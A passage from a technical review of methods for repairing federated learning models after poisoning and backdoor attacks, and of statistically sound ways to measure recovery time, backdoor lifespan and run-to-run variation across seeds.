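with β = 0.3. Suppose honest influence is 1.0 in every round, and removing the attackers changes it by 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the first four. The running totals are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.6, and the limits are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The server goes back to the third stored model.

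Honest clients then train from that model. The server keeps the direction of each new update but rescales it to the length of the update it stored from the same client in the corresponding round. If the old length was 2.0 and the new one is 0.5, the server multiplies the new update by four. FedEraser, an earlier method, rescales in the same way but stores updates from rounds at fixed intervals and starts from the initial model.

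Jiang and colleagues tested Crab with 20 clients and 40 rounds. Crab typically rolled back to round 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious, and to round 2 or 3 when half were. Rollback therefore typically saved at most seven rounds, and most of the saving came from repeating only 60% of the rounds.

The selection rule also treats an attacker as having had no effect if the server stored none of its updates. Jiang and colleagues infer that the attacker's contribution was negligible, but small, unusual updates that plant a backdoor might go unstored for the same reason. The limit of 30% can also leave part of a backdoor in the starting model.

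Jiang and colleagues call the recovery "certified" because they bound the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one. The bound offers little reassurance because it grows with the number of rounds and assumes both runs start from the same model. It therefore doesn't account for any poison in the rollback model, the main risk that Crab adds.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* presents Fed-ADR, a framework whose recovery scheme limits the history differently, by dividing training into windows of ten rounds. If the detector finds attackers by the end of a window, the server excludes them and reconstructs only that window, using the same kind of estimate as FedRecover. Clients send exact updates in the window's first two rounds, its last two and every third round, or roughly six rounds in ten.

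Shaaban and colleagues report that detection and recovery raised MNIST accuracy from about 9% to 90%, with at least 20 times less computation than retraining. This reduction must come mainly from repairing only a small part of the run. If one repair takes six exact rounds, a twentyfold reduction requires a training run of at least 120 rounds. The scheme also depends on prompt detection, because an attack missed in one window poisons the starting model of the next.

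### Subtracting past updates

If the server knows what an attacker sent, it could simply take those updates out of the current model. FedTrident does this when it excludes a client a:

$$w' = w - \frac{1}{\bar n}\sum_t \Delta_t^a$$

Here Δ_t^a are the updates from a that passed the filter, and n̄ is the average number of updates the server accepted in those rounds. The method needs only one running total per client and no extra work from the clients.

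The formula ignores how later training responded to the poisoned model. Liu and Papadimitratos argue that the resulting inaccuracy is smaller when attackers are excluded early. The one-parameter model from the previous section shows how quickly it can grow. Suppose an attack moves the parameter by 10 and each honest round removes a tenth of the remaining error. Subtracting 10 right after the attack restores the parameter. After 15 rounds, honest training has already reduced the error to 2.1, and subtracting 10 changes it to −7.9. From the seventh round on, subtracting 10 leaves a larger error than not subtracting at all.

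Honest training does not repair damage in a flat direction, but subtracting the attackers' contribution would still work there after any delay. Subtraction is therefore most useful for the damage that passive recovery leaves behind, although the server cannot easily distinguish this damage from the kind that honest training repairs. Larger cohorts help by shortening the delay before the server excludes the attackers.

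Liu and Papadimitratos report that FedTrident kept performance close to that of a system without attackers. On average it beat the best of eight other defences by 9.49% on recall of the attacked class and by 4.47% on attack success rate. These figures measure the combined effect of filtering, exclusion and subtraction, not the contribution of subtraction alone.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more aggressive version called FAUN. The server averages each detected client's last ten updates, then uses a small set of clean data to search for the limited change that would make this average as harmful as possible. It removes the altered average from the model during the first ten rounds, while honest clients continue training. The honest clients then finish the repair through further training.

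The published formulas appear to contain a sign error, because the removal step as written moves the model to the point that the search selected for its high loss. The experiments presumably used the opposite sign.

The results below are for MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious, and similar data on each client. The accuracy figures are for recovery from an untargeted attack, and the attack success rates are for recovery from a backdoor.

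| Method | Rounds | Accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Time after untargeted attack (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAUN | 50 | 96.3 | 0.5 | 124 |
| FedRecover | 200 | 92.7 | 0.5 | 790 |
| FedEraser | 200 | 95.3 | 1.1 | 490 |
| Crab | 200 | 93.6 | 0.8 | 376 |
| Retraining | 200 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 406 |

In simulation, FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining. It reduces the clients' work but adds a great deal to the server's, and the simulation's running time includes both.

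FAUN was clearly the fastest, but the comparison did not test retraining for only 50 rounds. At the measured speed, that would take about 102 seconds, less than FAUN took. FedAvg reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST in 50 rounds in the 2023 experiments, so shorter retraining might well match FAUN here. On the harder CIFAR-10 dataset, Zhao and colleagues report that FAUN raised accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2%, while retraining reached 84.5%. They also report that FAUN cut backdoor success from 88.2% to 1.3%.

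FAUN is also limited by its need for clean data. When Cao and colleagues repaired a poisoned MNIST model by training it on clean data alone, they needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover. The results were much worse when the examples had a different mix of digits from the clients' data. FAUN may need less clean data, since honest clients do most of the later training.

### Broken histories and secure aggregation

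Most of these experiments included every client in every round. Client sampling leaves gaps in each client's history, and some methods handle these gaps much better than others.

FedRecover is the most vulnerable to client sampling, although Cao and colleagues say that it also works when the server samples clients. For each client, L-BFGS needs old and new updates from the same two rounds. With 1,000 clients and 20 warm-up rounds, only about 2% of clients would have appeared at least twice at n = 10, compared with 61% at n = 100. At n = 10, the average client would appear only about twice in all 222 exact rounds, so the server would have almost no updates left to estimate. The server could ask clients to compute gradients for both the old and the new model, but this would double their work.

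Repeating an old round also requires the same clients to be online again, which is unlikely with phones. Khan and colleagues conclude that FedRecover is incompatible with cross-device training.

| Method | What the server stores | Effect of gaps in client histories | With secure aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | Nothing | None | Works |
| Rollback | Past models and lists of participants | None | Works |
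| FedRecover | Every model and every update | Too few pairs to estimate curvature | Fails |
| Crab | About 42% of updates | Needs one past update per repeated round, but from clients that are online again | Fails |
| Fed-ADR | Recent models and updates | Few clients appear twice in a ten-round window | Fails |
| FedTrident | One total per client | None for the subtraction itself; exclusion takes longer | Fails |
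| FAUN | Last ten updates per client, plus clean data | The updates may span 1,000 rounds at n = 10 | Fails |

The five methods that fail in the last column do so because they depend on individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Most detectors also need individual updates, so even retraining and rollback would need some other way to identify the attackers, such as a report that certain devices are compromised.

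Methods that keep individual updates also need more storage as the cohort grows. With ResNet-18 and 2,000 rounds, FedRecover would need about 900 gigabytes for a cohort of n = 10 and 9 terabytes for n = 100. A stored history is a privacy risk if someone later breaks into the server.

### When detection errs

If the detector misses an attacker, every method leaves some of that attacker's influence in place. During retraining, the attacker can send poisoned updates again. FedRecover also uses the attacker's old updates as the starting point for estimates, so the attacker affects the estimated rounds as well as the exact ones.

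On MNIST, Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover still matched retraining closely after an untargeted attack, except under FedAvg when the detector missed at least 40% of attackers. Khan and colleagues obtained worse results on FEMNIST, where 60 of 300 clients were malicious. When the detector missed 10% of attackers and wrongly excluded 10% of honest clients, accuracy after recovery was 74%, compared with a best possible 82%. When both error rates were 50%, accuracy was 59%, only two points above the poisoned model's.

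The second result is unsurprising because 30 attackers and 120 honest clients remained, so the malicious fraction was still 20%, as it had been before exclusion. Retraining with these clients would have faced the same problem. An operator should estimate the malicious fraction that will remain before starting any repair.

If an honest client is excluded by mistake, retraining and reconstruction lose only that client's data. Subtraction does more damage because it removes useful training from the model. FAUN could make this worse, since it deliberately amplifies the supposed harm before removing it.

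### Checking the repair

Researchers can compare a repaired model with a retrained one, but an operator who repaired a model to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare it with.

FedTrident offers a partial solution for attacks that make a model confuse two classes. Its detector estimates which classes the attackers are targeting, so the server can test those classes. The server discards a new model if, in one round, recall falls or the rate of this confusion rises by more than 0.1. The test requires labelled data and does not cover hidden triggers.

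Both Jiang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also use membership inference, which tries to tell whether particular data was used to train a model. If membership inference does no better than chance on the excluded clients' data, the model has probably forgotten that data. But a model can be repaired without forgetting the data. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, membership inference succeeded 69.3% of the time after FedEraser, well above the 50% expected by chance, even though accuracy was 95.3% and the backdoor worked only 1.1% of the time. An operator who wants a working model should give more weight to accuracy and attack success than to membership inference.

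## Defining and measuring recovery time

To say when a model has recovered, an operator has to decide what level it should return to and how long it must stay there. Researchers make these choices differently, so the same training run can have several recovery times.

### What to compare the model with

In this invented example, attackers damage a model during rounds 101 to 110. A matched clean run covers the same rounds without the attack. The figures are accuracy percentages.

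| Round | Clean run | Attacked run | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 110 | 82 | 55 | 27 |
| 120 | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| 130 | 86 | 78 | 8 |
| 140 | 87 | 81 | 6 |
| 150 | 88 | 84 | 4 |
| 160 | 88 | 86 | 2 |
| 170 | 89 | 87 | 2 |
| 180 | 89 | 88 | 1 |

By round 140 the model has regained its pre-attack accuracy of 80%. But it would have gone on improving without the attack, and it still trails the clean run by six points. Other references give later recovery times for the same curve:

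| Reference | Level required | Rounds after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy just before the attack | 80% | 30 |
| Fixed target | 85% | 50 |
| Model retrained without the attackers | 87% (assumed) | 60 |
| Matched clean run at the same round | Within 1 point | 70 |

Pre-attack accuracy is a fair reference when training has nearly converged. Engineers often compare other systems with their pre-disruption performance too. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, describes the usual measure of loss as the area between that level and observed performance. But a model in mid-training has no stable level to return to, as a metro normally does. Using pre-attack accuracy also requires the operator to know when the attack began, as rollback does, and a single round is a noisy baseline. Kaur and colleagues averaged the five rounds before their attack, in a system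 where accuracy normally fluctuated by 2 to 3 points per round.

A fixed target suits an operator who needs a model good enough to use. The model must be able to reach the target when there is no attack. *Hidden in Rounds* (Bashir and Dagiuklas, 2026), a study of federated learning over busy Wi-Fi networks, set each target below the level that an undisturbed run reached and held. But a low target makes recovery look fast. With a target of 75%, the model above would recover in 20 rounds.

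A retrained model shows what a repair could achieve, but it is trained without the excluded clients' data. In the matched clean run, those clients train honestly, so comparing the attacked run with it isolates the effect of the attack. Only an experimenter can produce this run, using the procedure in the next section, so the operator of a live system has to use one of the other references.

### Peak damage, area and remaining gap

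Let A_t be the attacked run's accuracy at round t, C_t the clean run's, and G_t = C_t − A_t the gap. The attack starts after round t_s and ends with round t_e, and training ends at round T. Three measures describe the damage:

$$\text{Peak damage} = \max_{t_s \le t \le T} G_t$$

$$\text{Area between the curves} = \sum_{t=t_s}^{T} G_t$$

$$\text{Remaining gap} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=T-W+1}^{T} G_t$$

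The remaining gap is an average over the last W rounds, which reduces the effect of noise. In the example, peak damage is 27 points. Linear interpolation between readings gives an area of about 635 point-rounds, where one point-round is a gap of one percentage point for one round. If the reference were a constant 80%, the area would be about 150, because later gains in accuracy would cancel much of the loss.

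*Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) cautions that the peak does not measure a disturbance's duration or total effect. The area measures the total effect but can't distinguish a deep, short dip from a shallow, long one. A gap of 30 points for 10 rounds and a gap of 3 points for 100 rounds both give 300 point-rounds. *RESMETRIC* (2025), a software tool for such measurements, therefore also measures the time below a threshold. If the threshold is a gap of 10 points, the first dip counts for 10 rounds and the second for none.

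The area also depends on the period over which it is measured. In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) divide the area under the actual curve by the area under the reference curve, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. In the example, the ratio is 0.91. Another 200 rounds with a constant one-point gap would raise it to 0.97, although the model would be no closer to the clean run. Strzoda and colleagues end the period when recovery is complete, which gives no endpoint for a run that never recovers. Experimenters should therefore use the same fixed period for every run they compare.

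### First crossing and sustained return

Let ε be the largest gap that counts as recovered. The first crossing is the first round after the attack in which the gap is no larger than ε. A sustained return requires the gap to stay that small for W rounds in a row:

$$R_{\text{first}} = \min\{k \ge 1 : G_{t_e+k} \le \varepsilon\}$$

$$R_W = \min\{k \ge 1 : G_{t_e+j} \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } j = k, \dots, k+W-1\}$$

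For a fixed target, G is the shortfall from the target and ε is zero. Suppose the target is 80% and accuracy in the ten rounds after an attack is:

| Round after the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 70 | 76 | 81 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 80 | 83 | 82 | 84 |

Accuracy first crosses the target in round 3 but then drops below it for two rounds. With W = 3, the sustained return begins in round 6, and the operator can confirm it in round 8.

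First crossing makes noisy runs look better because one lucky round is enough. Suppose a model's average accuracy stays one point below the target, with normally distributed noise that is independent between rounds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the model has an 82% chance of crossing the target at least once in ten rounds. With a standard deviation of 0.32 points, the chance is 0.8%. Averaging over ten times as many clients would reduce the noise by about that much, so under first crossing a small cohort can appear to recover when a large one with the same average accuracy does not.

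McMahan and colleagues used first crossing to measure training speed. They replaced each round's accuracy with the best so far and recorded when that curve reached the target. This is reasonable if the operator can save and use the model from the best round, but misleading if users always receive the latest model.

Sustained return has the opposite bias. If a recovered model averages one point above the target, with noise of one point, it has only an 18% chance of staying above the target for ten rounds in a row. Bashir and Dagiuklas require accuracy to stay at or above the target for the rest of the run, which is harder to satisfy in longer runs. A compromise is to apply the criterion to a moving average. In the series above, the average of the latest three rounds first reaches 80% in round 7.

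### Criteria for backdoors

For a backdoor, the gap to track is the attacked model's attack success rate minus a clean model's rate on the same trigger inputs. Cao and colleagues exclude test inputs whose true class is the attacker's target class. With ten equally common classes, including those inputs would give even a perfect model a success rate of 10%.

Most studies of persistent backdoors report a lifespan instead. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, which presents an attack designed to last, define it as

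$$L(\gamma) = \max\{t : B_t > \gamma\} - t_e$$

where B_t is the attack success rate at round t and γ is a threshold, often 50%.

Papers define lifespan differently. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the measure, describe it in words as the first round below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round above it. Suppose the success rate in the eight rounds after an attack is 80, 62, 48, 55, 47, 52, 44 and 41%. It first falls below a 50% threshold in round 3 but is last above it in round 6. *SDBA* (2024), which describes another persistent attack, counts from the first round of the attack instead of the last. If the attack ran from round 1 to round 40, the same backdoor would have a lifespan of 45 rounds.

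The choice of threshold can change the measured recovery time greatly or hardly at all. One of Dai and Li's backdoors had a lifespan of 1,106 rounds at a threshold of 50% and 1,120 at 40%. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, every backdoor settled below 50% within the first measurement window of 20 rounds, but two had not settled below 20% when training ended about 900 rounds later.

Kaur and colleagues use two measures of durability. Threshold durability is the number of rounds until the success rate falls below a threshold of 50, 40, 30, 25 or 20% and stays below it. Volatility durability is the number of rounds until the standard deviation of the last ten success rates falls below 10, 5 or 3 points.

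The volatility measure shows when the backdoor's success rate has stabilised, but the backdoor may still work. A backdoor that worked on exactly 80% of trigger inputs in every round would have a standard deviation of zero and pass all three tests. In one of the two cases where the success rate never settled below 20%, the standard deviation fell below 3 points after 886 rounds. Low volatility is still useful because it shows that the success rate is steady enough to compare with a clean model's.

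The same caution applies to ordinary accuracy. Cao and colleagues treat a model as converged when its test error has fallen by no more than 0.1% in 20 rounds. This rule suits their purpose of comparing how much training is required, but a model stuck near random guessing would also satisfy it.

### Rounds, updates, traffic and time

Recovery time also depends on the unit of measurement. Recovery experiments rarely report more than one unit, but ordinary training shows how much the choice can matter. McMahan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on non-IID handwritten digits until it reached 99% accuracy. The table converts their round counts into three other units:

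| Clients per round | Rounds | Client updates | Traffic (gigabytes) | Elapsed time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 956 | 956 | 13 | 956 |
| 10 | 206 | 2,060 | 27 | 603 |
| 100 | 97 | 9,700 | 129 | 503 |

The traffic column assumes each client downloads and uploads all 1.66 million parameters at four bytes each. The time column assumes the server waits for the slowest client and client times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute. The average wait is then 1 minute for one client, 2.9 for ten and 5.2 for a hundred. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) uses the same kind of distribution to simulate slow clients.

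Sampling a hundred clients per round instead of one cuts the number of rounds by 90% and the elapsed time by just under half, but requires ten times as many updates. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that larger cohorts generally needed fewer rounds but many more training examples to reach a given accuracy.

Elapsed time can also change while the number of rounds stays the same. In one of Bashir and Dagiuklas's tests with 50 clients, training took an average of 8.6 rounds on both a lightly loaded and a saturated network, but estimated communication time rose from 52 to 133 seconds. *Papaya* (2021), which describes a large-scale federated learning system, reports both hours and client communication trips. At the highest load, accepting updates as they arrived was five times as fast as waiting for complete rounds and needed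 an eighth as many trips.

Elapsed time matters most to people using a damaged model, while updates and traffic determine the burden on clients. If a study reports the number of rounds, cohort size, model size and average round duration, readers can convert between rounds, updates, traffic and elapsed time.

### Runs that never recover

Some runs end before the model meets the criterion. Assumpcao and Villas avoid waiting for recovery by cancelling any round that increases the loss by more than a set rate and restoring the last approved model. For experiments that do wait, a sensible limit is the number of rounds needed to retrain from scratch, since a slower recovery saves no rounds. *FedUP* (2025) repairs a model by setting some weights to zero and training further. Its upper bound on its own recovery time is the number of rounds needed to retrain from scratch multiplied by the share of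 weights set to zero.

Suppose five runs are each limited to 100 rounds. Three recover after 20, 35 and 60 rounds, and two have not recovered by round 100. Dropping those two gives an average recovery time of about 38 rounds, which ignores the slowest runs. Recording them as 100 gives 63, which is only a lower bound on the true average. The experimenter can correctly report that three of the five runs recovered within 100 rounds and that the median recovery time across all five was 60 rounds.

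Statisticians call the two unfinished runs right-censored. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) explains that such data records either the time of the event or the time observation stopped, whichever came first. Each run therefore needs two entries, the number of rounds and whether the model had recovered. With a sustained criterion, observation effectively stops before the limit. If W = 10 and the limit is 100 rounds, a return that starts after round 91 cannot be confirmed.

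The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses both kinds of run to estimate the share still unrecovered after t rounds. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to computer programs stopped at a time limit. In the notation here,

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j:\, t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{u_j}\right)$$

where d_j is the number of runs that recover at time t_j, and u_j is the number still unrecovered and under observation just before then.

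Suppose one of the two unrecovered runs had crashed at round 50. The estimate falls to 4/5 = 0.8 at round 20 and to 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 at round 35. Only two runs are still under observation at round 60, so the estimate falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. Dropping the crashed run would give 0.25, and assuming it would never have recovered would give 0.4.

*Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) points out that the estimator assumes the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its chance of recovery. A random crash satisfies this assumption. If the experimenter stopped the run at round 50 because it seemed unlikely to recover, the estimate of 0.3 is probably too optimistic.

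The symbols for missing values in published tables are also easy to misread. McMahan and colleagues use a dash for runs that never reached the target accuracy, and Kaur and colleagues use "NA" for backdoors that never settled below a threshold. In Dai and Li's table of lifespans, however, a dash means the attack failed to plant a backdoor, so there was nothing to recover from.

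## Testing recovery against run-to-run variation

Two training runs with the same settings usually end with different accuracies, even without an attack. This variation hardly matters right after a severe attack, when the damaged model may be 27 points less accurate than the clean one. Towards the end of recovery, the gap is only a point or two and could be due to chance.

Many federated experiments nevertheless use a single random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, because simulating hundreds of rounds takes a lot of computing time. *FedAdaVR* (2026), which presents a training method for small cohorts, used one seed for most of its experiments. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) justifies using one seed on the grounds that preliminary runs varied much less between seeds than between the methods it compared. This reasoning holds when the effect is large,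 but not for recovery, where the gap shrinks until it is no larger than the variation between seeds.

### Sources of variation and their sizes

Runs of the same configuration can differ for five main reasons:

- Starting weights: training normally begins from random parameters.
- Data split: experimenters usually divide one public dataset among simulated clients at random.
- Client schedule: the server draws a random cohort in each round.
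- Batch order: each client shuffles its examples before training on them.
- Non-deterministic computation: the same program with the same seeds can round its numbers differently each time.

The data split can greatly affect accuracy. In *FedGPS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 models for 500 rounds, using five of ten clients in each round. FedAvg's best accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 84.2% over five random splits, although all five used the same setting for how unevenly to distribute the classes. Comparing an attacked run on one split with a clean run on another would therefore be nearly meaningless.

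They also repeated the training on each fixed split with three seeds, which changed the starting weights and the client schedule. The standard deviation of FedAvg's accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points across splits. On the noisiest split, a variant of FedAvg with momentum beat FedAvg by 1.7 points with the first seed but was 0.7 points worse on average over all three.

Backdoor measurements may vary even more. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which tests backdoor defences for systems that detect network intrusions, reports variation between seeds of 0.10 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 in its stress tests. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites an earlier study in which implementation differences alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Like accuracy on a single class, an attack success rate covers a narrow and often small set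 of inputs. Kaur and colleagues' test set had 190 videos of crimes and accidents, and only the dark ones contained the trigger, so a single video changed the success rate by more than half a percentage point.

Controlling one source of variation may barely reduce the total if others remain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the final loss of small language models, training five for each condition. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. If the two sources had added independently, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. Fixing the data order reduced the variation by only 7%, probably because any small disturbance is enough to change the course of training.

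A seed setting may also control less than the experimenter expects. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, changing the seed changed the starting weights but not the batch order. The study therefore describes the standard deviations across its three runs as lower bounds.

### Why variation across rounds is different

Kaur and colleagues report a normal fluctuation of 2 to 3 points per round. This is variation within one model as it trains, so it does not show how far apart two separately trained models would end up.

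To see the difference, write the accuracy of run j at round t as

$$A_{j,t} = \mu_t + u_j + v_{j,t}$$

where μ_t is the average over all possible runs, u_j is the amount by which run j is persistently better or worse, and v_{j,t} is its fluctuation in that round. Let the standard deviations of u and v be σ_u and σ_v. If the fluctuations are independent, the average over J runs and W rounds has a variance of

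$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{JW}$$

Averaging over more rounds reduces only the second term. If σ_u is 2 points and σ_v is 2.5, averaging 100 rounds of one run gives a standard error of 2.02 points, while averaging a single round from each of five runs gives 1.43.

In their tables, Kaur and colleagues report averages over five runs and the standard deviation of backdoor success across rounds (5.8 to 7.4 points), but not the spread between runs. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the differences between configurations are due to chance.

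### Building matched runs

A matched clean run removes much of the variation by sharing the attacked run's random choices. An experimenter can build the pair as follows:

1. Train to the round before the attack and save the model, along with anything else the server carries between rounds, such as momentum.
2. Save the data split and the list of sampled clients for every later round. Both runs read these files.
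3. Give each client its own random stream, with a seed computed from the run's seed, the client's number and the round.
4. Give the attack a separate stream. If it drew from a shared generator, every later draw would shift, and honest clients would no longer train on the same batches in both runs.
5. Add up the client updates in a fixed order, such as by client number, regardless of which client finishes first.
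6. Use the same machine and software versions for both runs, with deterministic GPU routines.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) follows a similar procedure, in which one seed determines the data split, client sampling, starting weights, batch order and any randomness in the attack. To make runs exactly repeatable, it also turns off the automatic selection of GPU routines, which may slow training slightly.

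The order of addition matters because computers round after each step. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Simulators often train clients in parallel and add their updates as they arrive, so the total can depend on the order in which clients finish.

Azuma and Nishio (2026) measured run-to-run variation in BlazeFL and Flower, a widely used framework, by running each configuration ten times on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, up to 32 of them training in parallel. BlazeFL simulates federated learning on one machine, giving each client a separate random stream and aggregating in a fixed order.

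| Configuration | Standard deviation of final accuracy (points) | Same model in every run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flower, no fixed seed | 1.24 | No |
| Flower, one global seed | 0.18 | No |
| BlazeFL, separate processes | 0.00 | Yes |
| BlazeFL, threads in one process | 0.00 | Yes |

With the global seed, Flower's runs were identical at the start of training. After the first aggregation, the outputs for a test example differed by about one part in a million, and the differences grew visibly from the third round. BlazeFL's models matched exactly after every round, and still matched when Azuma and Nishio varied the number of parallel clients from 1 to 64.

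The test lasted only five rounds, and BlazeFL's model had reached just 20.5% accuracy by the end, so the 0.18 points are weak evidence about the effect of rounding over hundreds of rounds. Azuma and Nishio do not claim that results will match across different machines, and they warn that some image-processing routines draw random numbers from the global stream instead of the client's own.

Flower can also produce identical runs if the experimenter fixes the order of aggregation. Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* when comparing FedAvg with UPGrad, an aggregation rule meant to avoid updates that harm any client. They also found that software versions had been changing between runs, so they pinned the versions.

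The experiments by Gwardys and colleagues show why each client's seed should include the round number. They restarted each client's random stream from the same seed in every round, so the client always saw its data in the same order. Training also skipped the last incomplete batch, so it left out the same examples every time. On a set of pet photographs, 20.7% of the training data went unused. UPGrad was 0.52 points better than FedAvg under this procedure, but only 0.07 points better when they used all the data. The procedure was therefore partly responsible for the result, even though the runs were perfectly matched.

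### Control pairs without an attack

Even matched runs drift apart for reasons unrelated to the damage, because once the attack has changed the model, the same batch produces a different update. If rounding differences can grow into measurable differences in accuracy, an attack will also cause some of this drift. The experimenter therefore needs a control pair with no attack in either run, to measure how much the procedure's results vary from run to run.

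The simplest control is to repeat the clean run exactly. In a deterministic simulator the two runs should match, and any difference means there is a mistake, such as a shared random stream. If the system is not deterministic, the difference measures the effect of computation alone. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes such a test for an image generator, using 24 training runs that shared every seed, and concludes that ordinary runs differed because of the random draws, not numerical noise.

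A difference of zero does not show how far the runs would drift apart after a harmless disturbance. To measure that, the experimenter can make a harmless change to one run during the rounds when the attack would have happened, such as reordering the batches of the clients that would have been malicious. Both runs then continue with the same schedule and seeds. If such pairs typically differ by 1.5 points 50 rounds later, a one-point gap after a real attack is not good evidence of lasting damage.

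The control pairs can also test the recovery criterion. If, in half of the pairs, the two runs fail to stay within one point of each other for ten rounds, the criterion would classify many undamaged models as unrecovered.

Gwardys and colleagues used a similar control to test whether UPGrad's benefit came from its direction or merely from disturbing the average update. They turned the average in a random direction, by the same angle that UPGrad would have turned it given the same client updates. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.17 points, compared with 0.92 for UPGrad on the same ten seeds. The control was imperfect because the random turns were smaller on average than UPGrad's.

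### Paired differences and the number of seeds

Each seed gives one attacked run, one clean run and one gap G between them. If the accuracy of each run has standard deviation σ and the two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the gap is

$$\sigma_G = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With σ = 2 points, the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs is 2.83 points if the runs are uncorrelated and 1.26 points if their correlation is 0.8. Uncorrelated runs would require five times as many pairs to reach the same precision.

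Running two methods with the same seeds does not guarantee that their accuracies will be highly correlated. Yang and colleagues ran FedAvg and its momentum variant on three shared seeds, and the correlation between their accuracies was about 0.8 on one data split and −0.3 on another. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of the correlation, but the experimenter should still calculate the standard deviation from the observed gaps instead of assuming that matching the seeds worked.

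With J pairs, an average gap Ḡ and an observed standard deviation s_G, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar G \pm t_{J-1}\,\frac{s_G}{\sqrt{J}}$$

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s_G. The value of t is 4.303 for three pairs, 2.776 for five and 2.093 for twenty. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its last two columns give the probability that a standard paired test at the 5% level will detect a real gap of one or two points.

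| Seeds | 95% interval (points) | Detects a 1-point gap | Detects a 2-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ±3.7 | 11% | 27% |
| 5 | ±1.9 | 21% | 61% |
| 10 | ±1.1 | 47% | 96% |
| 20 | ±0.7 | 81% | over 99% |

Federated learning studies commonly use three to five seeds, which would usually be too few to detect a lasting loss of one point. *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five matched seeds to measure how much uneven client data worsened models of physical processes. In one test the error rose by an average of 2.95 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.29 to 6.19.

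Small samples can also produce false findings. *When Does Trust Help?* first used three seeds and found a large, statistically significant difference between defences on one dataset. With six seeds, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.20). In another result for a defence, the estimated attack success rate rose from 0.36 to 0.48 when the number of seeds doubled.

### Showing that a gap has closed

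It is a common mistake to declare recovery because the attacked and clean runs do not differ significantly. The fewer seeds an experiment uses, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) avoid this mistake in *MedFL-Stress*, a study of brain scans from simulated hospitals. Over five matched seeds, they found no significant difference between FedAvg and a variant that gives more weight to struggling hospitals (p = 0.436). They attribute this partly to the low power of five seeds and do not conclude that the methods are equally good.

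An equivalence test is the right test here because it checks whether the true gap is within a chosen margin. The experimenter first sets the margin ε, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one with the null hypothesis that the true gap is ε or more and the other with the null hypothesis that it is −ε or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the data support a gap within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −ε and ε.

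Suppose five pairs have gaps of 2.1, −0.4, 1.3, 0.2 and −1.2 points. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.3. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.0, so the average gap is not significantly different from zero. But the 90% interval runs from −0.9 to 1.7, which extends past a margin of one point, so the experimenter cannot claim recovery within that margin. Twenty pairs with the same average and standard deviation would give a 90% interval of −0.1 to 0.9, which supports recovery within one point.

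Gwardys and colleagues tested differences in accuracy against a margin of ±0.5 points, the smallest difference they considered worth acting on. Their results include every possible outcome of this test. Positive differences favour UPGrad.

| Comparison | Seeds | Average difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, uneven split | 15 | +0.78 | 0.55 to 1.01 | The difference exceeds the margin |
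| Pet photographs, some data unused | 10 | +0.52 | 0.33 to 0.71 | There is a difference, but it may be within the margin |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 15 | −0.23 | −0.66 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| CIFAR-10, uneven split, half the clients per round | 10 | +0.04 | Inside ±0.5 | Equivalent |

An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either of the last two comparisons, but only the final one establishes equivalence.

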